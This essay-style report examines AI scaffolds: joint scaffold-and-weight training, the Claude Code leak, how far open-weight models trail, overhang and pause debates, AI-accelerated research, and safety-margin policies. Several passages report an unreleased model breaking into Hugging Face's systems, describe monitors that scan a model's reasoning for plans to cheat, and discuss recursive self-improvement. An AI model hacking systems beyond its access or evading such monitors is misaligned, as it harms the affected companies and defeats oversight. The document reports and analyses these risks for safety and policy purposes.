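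One test question asked where Octavie Coudreau's husband was born. The starting scaffold gave the model two turns and showed it one short passage per search. The model's first search found his name, Henri Coudreau, but not his birthplace. It used its second turn to search again, so it had no turn left to answer, and it failed all eight times. The scaffold from joint training allowed three searches and four turns, listed what the model had already found, and instructed it to look for something new. With this scaffold and its new weights, the model gave the correct answer, Sonnac, all eight times.

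WHALE still depends on a leading model from another company to write the scaffolds. *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) replaces that model with one that learns to write them. It uses two models, an Engineer and a Solver, both from the 9-billion-weight class of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. The Engineer reads feedback from earlier attempts and writes a scaffold as a short program. The Solver then attempts a task in that scaffold, or in the default one if the program fails a validity check. Reinforcement learning uses the result to train both models, each on the text it wrote. Every third round trains only the Solver, so it can adjust to the Engineer's changes.

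| Test | Scaffold alone | Weights alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered by searching Wikipedia (WHALE) | 38.3% | 38.3% | 48.3% |
| AIME mathematics problems (WHALE) | 0.4% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Chess puzzles (WHALE) | 19.8% | 22.2% | 29.8% |
| Simulated household tasks (JoMoHa) | 80.5% | 89.5% | 97.0% |

Joint training beat the better of the two separate methods by 7 to 10 points on every test. The 28.3% on AIME mentioned earlier came from a version of WHALE with shorter training phases. Wu and colleagues also ran WHALE on the household tasks, where it scored 80.5%, but methods often do worse when competitors run them.

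The WHALE rows somewhat overstate the advantage of joint training, because it had the full budget of both separate methods. In a fairer comparison, Kim and colleagues spent the whole training budget first and then searched for a scaffold. This scored 43.0% on the Wikipedia questions and 15.6% on AIME, 5 and 9 points below WHALE. They think long training in one scaffold fits the model too closely to that scaffold, so a later one helps less.

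When a company builds a scaffold for someone else's finished model, its work is much like that late search, which added only 0.2 points on AIME to what training had already achieved. This supports the view that a developer who controls both the model and the scaffold has an advantage. But the starting scaffold was crude and the model had only 2 billion weights, so the size of the advantage may be quite different for a commercial product.

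Joint training can also make performance much worse. When Wu and colleagues first tried long alternating phases on the household tasks, the success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 31.5% over the next three stages. To find out why, they tested two successive versions of the Solver with the same saved scaffold.

| | No learned scaffold | Saved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Solver | 82.5% | 78.5% |
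| Later Solver | 48.0% | 31.0% |

Most of the fall came from the Solver itself getting worse, perhaps because it had trained in scaffolds that no longer suited it. The same scaffold also lowered the later version's score by 17 points, compared with 4 for the earlier version. In one task, the Solver had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The later version did this in 14 turns on its own. In the saved scaffold, the program never registered the cleaning because of a bookkeeping error, so it kept sending the Solver back to clean the sponge until time ran out.

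When the two models were trained together on the same results, but without the extra measures Wu and colleagues used to coordinate them, they reached 88.5%, a point below training the Solver alone.

Both experiments used open-weight models, which weakens the argument that joint training leads to concentration. A scaffold company can't train Claude, but it can train a published Qwen model inside its own product. Joint training therefore puts scaffold companies at a disadvantage only if they depend on closed models, and it may give them a reason to switch to open ones.

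### The Claude Code leak

If a scaffold is worth this much to its owner, companies may need to guard it as carefully as they guard weights. Some evidence about this comes from Anthropic, which accidentally published the source code of Claude Code at the end of March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, puts the leak at about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model, and Anthropic said it exposed no sensitive customer data. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) traces the leak to a routine update containing a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the code. The archive also revealed features that Anthropic had built but not released, such as an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is away.

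Anthropic could not get the code back. By the time it removed the package, people had copied it more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic sent a copyright notice to GitHub, the main website for sharing code, which took down about 8,100 projects. Some were legitimate copies of code that Anthropic itself had made public. TechDefused reports that the company soon limited its claim to one project and 96 copies.

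The most visible response to the leak came from independent developers. heise's *Claude Code Leak* attributes Claw-Code to the developer Sigrid Jin, who had help from OpenAI's Codex. Claw-Code is a rewrite of the core design in another programming language, and its creators say it contains none of Anthropic's files. Axios judged that the leak also gave every competitor a free lesson in building a coding agent.

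Noles (2026), in *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*, notes that OpenAI had already released its scaffold, the software behind Codex's command-line tool, as open source, and that it trained a model, GPT-5-Codex, specifically to work in it. Noles interprets this as a bet that OpenAI's advantage lies elsewhere, such as in its models and access to customers. Anthropic kept its scaffold secret, which suggests that it valued the scaffold more than OpenAI did.

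Gundlach and colleagues argue that the need to protect a scaffold depends on how closely it is tied to one model. If each works well only with the other, a thief needs both. If the scaffold works with many models, one leak could improve all of them. They suggest that a company could make a stolen scaffold less useful by making it rely on outside tools that only legitimate organisations can reach.

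The available evidence suggests that scaffolds often work with more than one model. The mathematics scaffold from Meta-Harness also helped models that the search had not used. In *JoMoHa*, the final scaffold added five points to both the final Solver and a much earlier version, so most of its value didn't depend on the exact weights. But both versions came from the same model, so the result might not hold for a different one.

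A leak also matters less if people already have something as good as what leaked. Liu and Han compared Claude Code with two other scaffolds on software repair and found few reliable differences. Claude Code's source code therefore probably added little to what a competent programmer could already use. One possible exception is CORE-Bench Hard, where Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code. Weights are much harder to replace, since nobody can rebuild a leading model by studying how a product works.

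Commercial value is also a poor guide to danger. A scaffold that made any open-weight model much better at hacking could justify the same protection as weights, even if it earned nothing. Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Nolan quotes, warned that leaked details of Anthropic's internal systems might also help skilled attackers get around its safeguards.

### How far open-weight models trail

The further open-weight models are behind closed models, the more a scaffold would have to make up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this gap in time. He takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests, then finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high.

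| Open-weight model | Score | First closed model to match it | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Earlier open models show no steady trend in how far they trail closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

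Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's time horizons. These figures are for the largest open models running on powerful servers. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Many people who download weights therefore can't run anything close to the frontier.

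Comparisons that use the same scaffold for every model also find a small gap. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 and about four points of Opus 4.8, at less than a fifth of the cost per test. In Hacktron's test, models searched for 15 security flaws that programmers had already fixed in a web application, and the open models did slightly worse. This is weaker evidence because Hacktron was testing its own product on a single application.

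Such tests don't show whether scaffolds narrow the gap, because closed models can use better scaffolds too. Suppose an open model solves 70% of tasks and a closed one 80%, and a new scaffold prevents half of each model's failures. The scores rise to 85% and 90%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to five, but the open model still fails one and a half times as often as the closed one.

Price may help the open model more. At launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. If the open model in the example also costs half as much, a user can make two attempts with it for the price of one with the closed model. If the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success, the second attempt raises the open model's chance of solving a task from 85% to almost 98%, compared with 90% for one attempt by the closed model.

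For many customers, the gap matters less than whether a model is good enough for the job. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the research firm RedMonk thinks open models became generally useful between April and July 2026. But Kimi K3 came only tenth on an index of practical agent tasks. A tailored scaffold could help most in such cases, by making an open model reliable enough at one job.

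So far, closed models have earned most of the revenue. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, had open weights. But closed models took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025, the latest period for which Tom's Hardware gives a figure. One explanation, from Interconnects, is that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and customers pay extra for those while open models catch up on the old ones.

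## Overhang, momentum and pauses

Competition makes scaffolds improve quickly, which seems bound to bring dangerous AI closer. But some people in AI safety have argued that early work on scaffolds could slow later progress by using up gains that would otherwise arrive all at once. They call these unrealised gains an *overhang*.

### Using up the easy gains

The argument dates from 2023, when companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models and far less on turning them into agents. It has three premises:

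1. Agents are neglected, so a small investment could improve them a great deal. This unused potential is "dry tinder". Once agents become profitable, money will pour in and somebody will make the easy improvements anyway.
2. Making those improvements early leaves fewer for later. If better agents bring AI progress forward by a day now, they give back about half a day later. Reasonable guesses range from 0 to 0.9.
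3. A later day is worth about twice as much as a day now. Researchers will be able to study systems closer to the dangerous ones, and governments respond mostly to what AI can already do.

Let *r* be the number of days returned later for each day gained now, and *v* the value of a later day compared with one today. The net effect on safety, counted in today's days, is

net effect = −1 + *r* × *v*

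The central guesses give −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so speeding up agents would be neither good nor bad.

| Days returned later (*r*) | Later day worth the same (*v* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*v* = 2) | Worth three times as much (*v* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −2.5 |

The last row lies outside the original range. It covers the possibility that faster progress now causes still faster progress later.

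At *v* = 2, the sign changes at *r* = 0.5, the middle of the guesses, so the answer depends on how neglected work on agents is. Across all kinds of progress, *r* has to average zero, because speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI one day closer. Neglected fields should therefore have a positive *r* and heavily funded ones a negative *r*. In the 2023 argument, *r* was above zero for most software work and well below zero for computer chips.

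Coding agents are no longer neglected. Claude Code alone was earning billions of dollars a year by early 2026, so by the argument's logic, further work on coding scaffolds now gains back little or no time. Conditions in routine office work may still resemble those of 2023, since tailored scaffolds gave small models large gains there.

It is also somewhat unclear where the overhang was. In METR's early test of GPT-4, OpenAI's post-training helped far more than METR's scaffolding, and reasoning training later produced even larger gains. Most of the unused potential in 2023 seems to have been in further training, which the argument was not mainly about.

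Early work also teaches engineers how to build agents, so they can build good scaffolds for the next model sooner. Work that reduces today's overhang may therefore shorten the time it takes to exploit a future one.

### Progress that attracts more progress

The opposing view is that visible progress draws in money and people, which then produce more progress. In 2023 the overhang argument's main defender wrote that he had seen people assert this but had not really seen anyone lay it out. The best statement of it is in *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay on the slightly different question of how quickly AI would catch up after a pause in large training runs.

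The essay divides the inputs to progress into chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which includes having enough skilled people in one place. A pause would reduce demand for all of them. Chip companies would invest less in research and production, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these inputs depend on one another and take time to build up, so they could not all recover at once. Conversely, a successful product raises demand for every input, and later work starts from a larger base.

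The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits this account. In a published discussion, *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, one participant was surprised that a chatbot with few uses at first had set off trillions of dollars in spending. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for more computation. By his figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year and makes up a growing share of the total, but it may not keep growing that fast.

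Spending on AI can have lasting effects even if investors turn out to be too optimistic. In Caballero's (2026) economic model, high share prices encourage companies to build AI capital, which increases production and shifts income towards people who save a lot. Their savings lower interest rates over time, which can sustain the larger stock of capital after share prices fall. The model doesn't estimate how likely this is.

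ChatGPT also supports the overhang argument in one respect. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that before ChatGPT's release, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text were already digital. AI companies could therefore expand quickly by redirecting resources that other industries had built up.

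The two views can both be right, because early work uses up good ideas when those are scarce, and its success brings in more money and people when those are scarce. Since 2023, momentum seems to have been the stronger effect for products that many people see and pay for, which puts *r* below zero for a scaffold like Claude Code. An improvement that only a few researchers notice would attract much less investment. Any value of *r* remains a guess, though, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without these products.

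### Readable scaffolds or end-to-end training

Another reason to favour scaffolds in the 2023 argument was that a scaffold built by people divides a job into steps that people can read and check. It also lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability, and weaker models are less likely to deceive their developers. If these claims are right, progress in scaffolds would be safer than equal progress in models.

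A critic disagreed, expecting developers to use reinforcement learning on long, complicated tasks instead, so that more of the planning would happen inside the model, where nobody could read it. At the time, he knew of almost no task on which dividing the work among several model calls beat a good prompt. When another reader pointed to Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft using several separate components, the critic accepted it as a good example. The argument's defender predicted that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, and that written reasoning and tools would matter more and more.

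The critic was largely right about training. Reinforcement learning has since produced some of the largest gains, including DeepSeek's, and strong models now need little scaffolding to repair software.

The defender was right that the trained models would still depend on written reasoning and ordinary tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did much worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the scaffold discarded its reasoning between moves. Dividing work among agents has helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

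Safety depends on whether people can still follow what the agent does. Reinforcement learning can make this harder, as it did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Automated searches now write many scaffolds, and people can read the code but didn't choose the steps in it. Scaffolds therefore offer less extra safety than the 2023 argument assumed, and probably not enough to make up for a negative *r*.

### Whether public testing helps the race

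In 2025 some critics argued that a large overhang still exists and that people keep underestimating it. They also complained that public evaluators such as METR miss dangerous abilities and make people too confident when they use weak scaffolds, but publicly do elicitation work that AI companies can copy when they build strong ones.

One reply was that the overhang had probably stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had brought out most of the easily reached abilities. On this view, spending vast amounts on inference might give the abilities of a model six to twelve months ahead, but would be too expensive to be practical. Even on this view, a serious effort might still get much more help with biological weapons out of existing models.

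METR's own scaffolds did about as well as Claude Code and Codex, which weakens the complaint about scaffolds, since companies had little to gain by copying METR's. Test tasks are probably more useful to developers than scaffolds are, because developers can run an automated search for scaffolds on a public benchmark, as Lee and colleagues did with Terminal-Bench.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by publishing their results and keeping the tasks private. The results are still useful, because developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and governments may not act until they know what AI can do. The defender of the 2023 argument made a "wild guess" that sharing information about capabilities does five to ten times as much good as harm.

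### AI that speeds up AI research

Momentum could become much stronger if AI does the research itself. A model that writes better scaffolds and training programs helps researchers develop the next model, which is then better at the same work. The experiments described earlier, in which AI agents wrote scaffolds for other models and post-trained small ones, tested parts of this loop. Scaffolds can improve fastest, because searching for a better one can take hours rather than months.

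If AI could design and develop its own successor without people, the result would be *recursive self-improvement*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two obstacles to this progress accelerating. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and each new generation could take months to train. But better algorithms let experiments and training runs use less computing power, which would partly remove both obstacles. Forethought concludes that the obstacles would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating.

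Work that AI can't speed up is another limit. Kwa, who has modelled what Anthropic's coding gains mean for its research, points out that faster coding can raise output only so far if the other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the work *a* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *a*)

If AI makes half of a job 12 times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would go only twice as fast. If AI makes 90% of the job 12 times faster, the whole job goes 5.7 times faster.

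METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on the actual speed-up. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of results, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the staff's estimates of their own productivity.

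| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 |

METR gave little weight to the 12-fold figure. It came from informal polls that staff answered with little effort, and a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, as the formula shows. The lower figure for all developers may mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

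METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI helped mostly by assisting researchers rather than by working alone. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work.

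The estimate has other weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team disagreed about some of it.

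In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gives the company's reason for the cuts, saying that explaining what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Sharing test results would help rivals less, because the results show that a company made progress but not how.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi infers from a naive extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. METR's evidence is too weak to support a date, because one year of faster progress at one company is consistent with either continuing acceleration or a single rise to a new steady rate.

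METR measured how fast Anthropic produces better models, so its estimate doesn't apply directly to a model with fixed weights. Faster research would produce better scaffolds for old models too, but it would also leave those models further behind the newest ones.

### A halt in training

On 12 September, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it.

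A government could go further and ban large training runs. Companies would still have their engineers, chips and customers, so they would keep working on existing models, and nobody can say with confidence how much that work would achieve. Some people therefore argue that a real pause would have to restrict every source of progress, including post-training, new data and elicitation.

AI has been compared with computer chips, which kept improving for decades because engineers had many independent ways to improve them. When chipmakers could no longer make a single processor core much faster, for example, they put several cores on one chip. AI developers may also have good methods that they neglect because training new models brings larger gains.

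The reply is that progress in chips also depended on steadily rising investment. A government that restricted funding and computing power could slow most kinds of AI progress without listing each one, although some research on algorithms would be hard to stop without aggressive enforcement. Defenders of the stricter view answer that even with constant spending, chips might have improved quadratically or cubically instead of exponentially, which would still be fast.

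In a rough calculation, growth of 1.5-fold a year gives a 58-fold improvement after ten years, while a cubic curve that starts at the same rate gives 13-fold and a quadratic one gives 9-fold. Restricting investment could therefore prevent most of the improvement, but an old model would still gain a great deal.

The feedback loop makes a late halt much harder. Suppose AI is six months from being able to improve itself without help. One estimate is that holding computing power constant would delay this by only six months, and that a ten-year delay would require cutting the inputs at least tenfold. The numbers are guesses, but they suggest that limits on investment work better before AI does most of the research. If governments wait until AI has caused mass unemployment, such limits may no longer be enough. This assumes that AI able to replace so many workers would also be close to automating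 AI research, which may be wrong.

### What happens when a halt ends

Ending a halt could release an overhang of its own. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* imagined a three-year pause that applied only to the largest training runs. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would multiply the computation that a given sum buys by 64. Better algorithms would contribute at least as much again, and companies' willingness to spend would double every year. The first large training run after the pause would then have an advantage of

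64 × 64 × 8 ≈ 32,800

This is probably far too high. The fourfold figure comes from two graphics cards released about two years apart, so three years would bring one and a half generations and an eightfold gain. If algorithms also improved only eightfold, the total would be 8 × 8 × 8, or 512.

The essay objects that all three factors depend on demand from AI developers, which a pause would reduce. Other commenters replied that demand from gamers and users of existing models would continue, and that most research would carry on if only the largest training runs stopped. One thought such a limited pause would leave about 90% of the overhang. The essay's objection is more convincing for a pause that also covers research, but the commenters' reply is more convincing if only large training runs are capped.

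A pause isn't necessarily harmful, even if the overhang is large. The worry is that researchers would have less time to study powerful models before those models became dangerous. According to the essay, this loss is large only if companies use up the overhang within months, or a year at most, because the final stretch might last only a couple of years even without a pause. Building data centres and running large training projects could easily take longer than that.

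Scaffolds would make the jump after a halt somewhat larger, because companies would improve them during the halt using old models. Scaffolds often work with more than one model, so the first new model could use several years of improvements immediately. One commenter nevertheless saw the shift towards scaffolds as a reason to favour a pause, because today's language models reason in text that people can follow. That benefit would depend on whether the halt also covered large-scale reinforcement learning on existing models.

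### Compute caps that fall over time

A permanent cap on training computation has a related problem. As training methods improve, by the yearly factor *g* used earlier, a fixed cap allows more capable models each year. To hold capability constant, a government would have to lower the cap after *t* years to

*C* / *g*ᵗ

where *C* is the original cap. The table starts from an invented cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and uses the earlier illustrative value of *g* = 3. The last column assumes that prompting and scaffolds also add a twofold gain every year, roughly the figure that Lifland and colleagues' method gave for frozen weights between 2020 and 2023, and that the two gains multiply in full.

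| Years after the cap begins | Cap if only training methods improve (FLOP) | Cap if scaffolds improve too (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

After five years, the cap in the middle column is only slightly above the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Far more organisations can afford a training run of that size than one of 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors would have to monitor many more of them. The last column probably falls too steeply, since gains from scaffolds seem to level off.

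A treaty could instead try to slow *g* by limiting research on algorithms. Ideas are hard to control, but testing them takes computing power, so limits on chips would slow this research too. Another commenter on the essay would rather delay new chip factories, arguing that a five-year delay in opening one would take longer to make up than lost software work.

A lower training cap does not affect weights that already exist. As scaffolds improve, a model that was legal when its developer trained it could become more capable than any new model the cap allows. To restrain such a model, a government would have to limit its use, which is much harder once people have downloaded the weights.

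## How safety policies and laws allow for later improvement

A developer can release a model that it expects to become more capable later, as long as it allows for the improvement. It can test the model with the best scaffold available, leave a margin between the result and the level it considers dangerous, repeat the tests later, monitor use, or withhold the weights. Companies and governments already use each of these measures to some extent. Once the weights are public, though, monitoring and later tests are much less effective, so safety depends almost entirely on the assessment before release and the margin.

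### Testing with the best current scaffold

Evaluators can avoid part of the error in a release assessment by using the same tools as attackers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, testers use the model's highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, its testers should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same.

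Some of OpenAI's danger levels apply to the model and its tools together. A model meets one of the "Critical" thresholds for hacking if, when equipped with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level, given "the right tools and access".

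This approach accounts for the argument's first premise, that a model's abilities depend on the system around it, but not the second, because nobody can test a model with scaffolds that don't exist yet. OpenAI accepts this and treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Companies may also fail to use the best current methods. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its own policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step prompting and choosing the best of several answers. Both techniques were public by early 2022. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had substantially underestimated its models.

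### Projecting what moderate effort would add

METR's 2024 guidelines also call for an estimate of what a moderate amount of later work would achieve. The evaluator first improves the agent on practice tasks, stopping after dealing with every major cause of failure, or with the five most important ones if new ones keep appearing. The evaluator then runs the agent on a separate set of test tasks and corrects the failures that a small, general fix would remove. If an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts and 25 of the failures are of this kind, counting those 25 as successes gives a projected score of 55%.

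The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR accepts that if another team tried a hundred strategies, one might still bring large gains within a week.

Evaluators have a lot of discretion in deciding which failures are easy to fix, so METR suggests that an outsider read the records of failed attempts. METR treats it as a sign of manipulation if the score falls after the evaluators exclude or rerun some attempts. If the agent scores much higher on the practice tasks than on the test tasks, it is probably fitted too closely to the practice tasks.

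METR also recommends checking projections afterwards, either by having a second team try to beat the result or by waiting to compare the projection with what people eventually got from the model. Nobody appears to have published either kind of check for a model assessed this way. METR's experiment with ten failed GPT-4o attempts tested only whether particular mistakes were fixable. AISI's runs with larger token budgets come closer to such a check, because they showed that its usual tests had underestimated the models, but AISI had made no projection to compare with the results. So it is unknown whether METR's method typically predicts too much improvement or too little.

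### How a safety margin works

A safety margin allows for improvement that nobody can predict in detail. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a sixfold margin measured in *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at the ability that comes from 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. With a sixfold margin, a model passes only if its tested ability matches that from 10²⁵ FLOP or less. If better scaffolds then triple its effective compute every year, a model that barely passed reaches 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 9 × 10²⁵ after two, which is 50% above the danger level.

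More generally, let *M* be the margin, *g* the yearly gain, and *u* the factor by which the original test underestimated the model. The margin lasts for

*t* = ln(*M* / *u*) / ln *g*

The table shows how long a sixfold margin lasts at different yearly rates of gain. Twofold is the rough estimate given earlier for frozen weights, threefold is a steady rate used for illustration, and tenfold is the trend that Lifland and colleagues estimated, which includes further training.

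| Yearly gain | Accurate test | Test that missed a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 10-fold | 9 months | 6 months |

A single discovery can also use up the whole margin. Davidson and colleagues found techniques that gave gains of more than a factor of 20 on particular tests, though much less on others. A sixfold margin in general ability might therefore be far too small for the one skill that matters, even if it is ample for most others.

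The margin a developer needs depends on how long it has to last. If the developer re-tests a hosted model every six months and can restrict it after a bad result, the margin only has to cover six months. For published weights, it has to cover the whole time people might use them. The next table shows the margin needed if the original test missed a factor of two.

| Yearly gain | Hosted model, re-tested every six months | Published weights, used for five years |
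|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.8 | 64 |
| 3-fold | 3.5 | 486 |
| 10-fold | 6.3 | 200,000 |

If gains level off, as in the second five-year illustration, the margin for published weights would be about 140, still far above six. The inputs are guesses, but the difference between the columns doesn't depend on their exact values.

Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold margin in October 2024. It admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish that margin, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the margin should be. The company replaced the number with informal estimates of how further research would affect its models. It also replaced a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation with the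 aim of matching the effort it expected from attackers.

This was honest about the state of the science, but it made the policy harder to check. An outsider can tell whether a test established a sixfold margin more easily than whether an informal estimate was careful enough.

### Repeating the tests

Anthropic originally planned to test its models again after three months of improvements in post-training. In 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and found that the extra time let its staff get better performance out of the models. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

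If a model's effective compute triples every year, it grows by a factor of 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six, so the longer wait requires a margin about 1.3 times as large. The longer wait is still worthwhile if better testing uncovers an underestimate larger than that.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no fixed interval for reassessing a model. The company reassesses a model after a significant change in how the model is offered, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding important features. These triggers cover OpenAI's own changes well, but a better scaffold from an outside programmer leads to a new assessment only if OpenAI notices it and decides that it matters. OpenAI does promise to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its tests "as needed".

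OpenAI also makes an exception for further training that takes little compute. A model it fine-tunes or distils from one below its "High" threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have risen significantly. This avoids a lot of repetitive testing, but the evidence from reasoning training suggests that developers should be quick to suspect such a rise.

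### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can catch improvements that tests missed, because it tracks what people and agents are actually doing. A company that sees customers using a new scaffold to break into computers can act even if it didn't predict the scaffold.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its leading models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The monitors work best when a model's written reasoning includes its plans, such as a plan to cheat.

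The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also protects only against uses the company can see, so it doesn't cover stolen or privately run weights.

### What the companies' policies now require

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many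 people had relied on when making important decisions.

The rewrite also changed how Anthropic allows for later improvement. Under the version in force in 2025, Anthropic asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a danger level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The assessment therefore had to account for ordinary progress but not for surprising advances. Under the current version, effective from 8 July 2026, Anthropic relies instead on a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it offers to the public.

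The reports are in one way better suited than a test at release to tracking changes in the risk from a fixed model. They cover an old model for as long as customers can use it, and each report has to consider safeguards and ways of causing harm as well as abilities. But the policy sets no minimum amount of elicitation and no numerical margin. It also doesn't specifically require Anthropic to repeat an old model's tests with the latest scaffolds, so a report could rely on results from the original release.

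In addition to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian law. Under this second policy, the company adds "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's example is treating a model as over a threshold when tests can't rule that out. This protects against uncertainty about what the model can do now, but it protects against later improvements only if evaluators include them in what they can't rule out.

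| Policy | Elicitation | Margin | New assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 1% of compute | Sixfold | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or three months |
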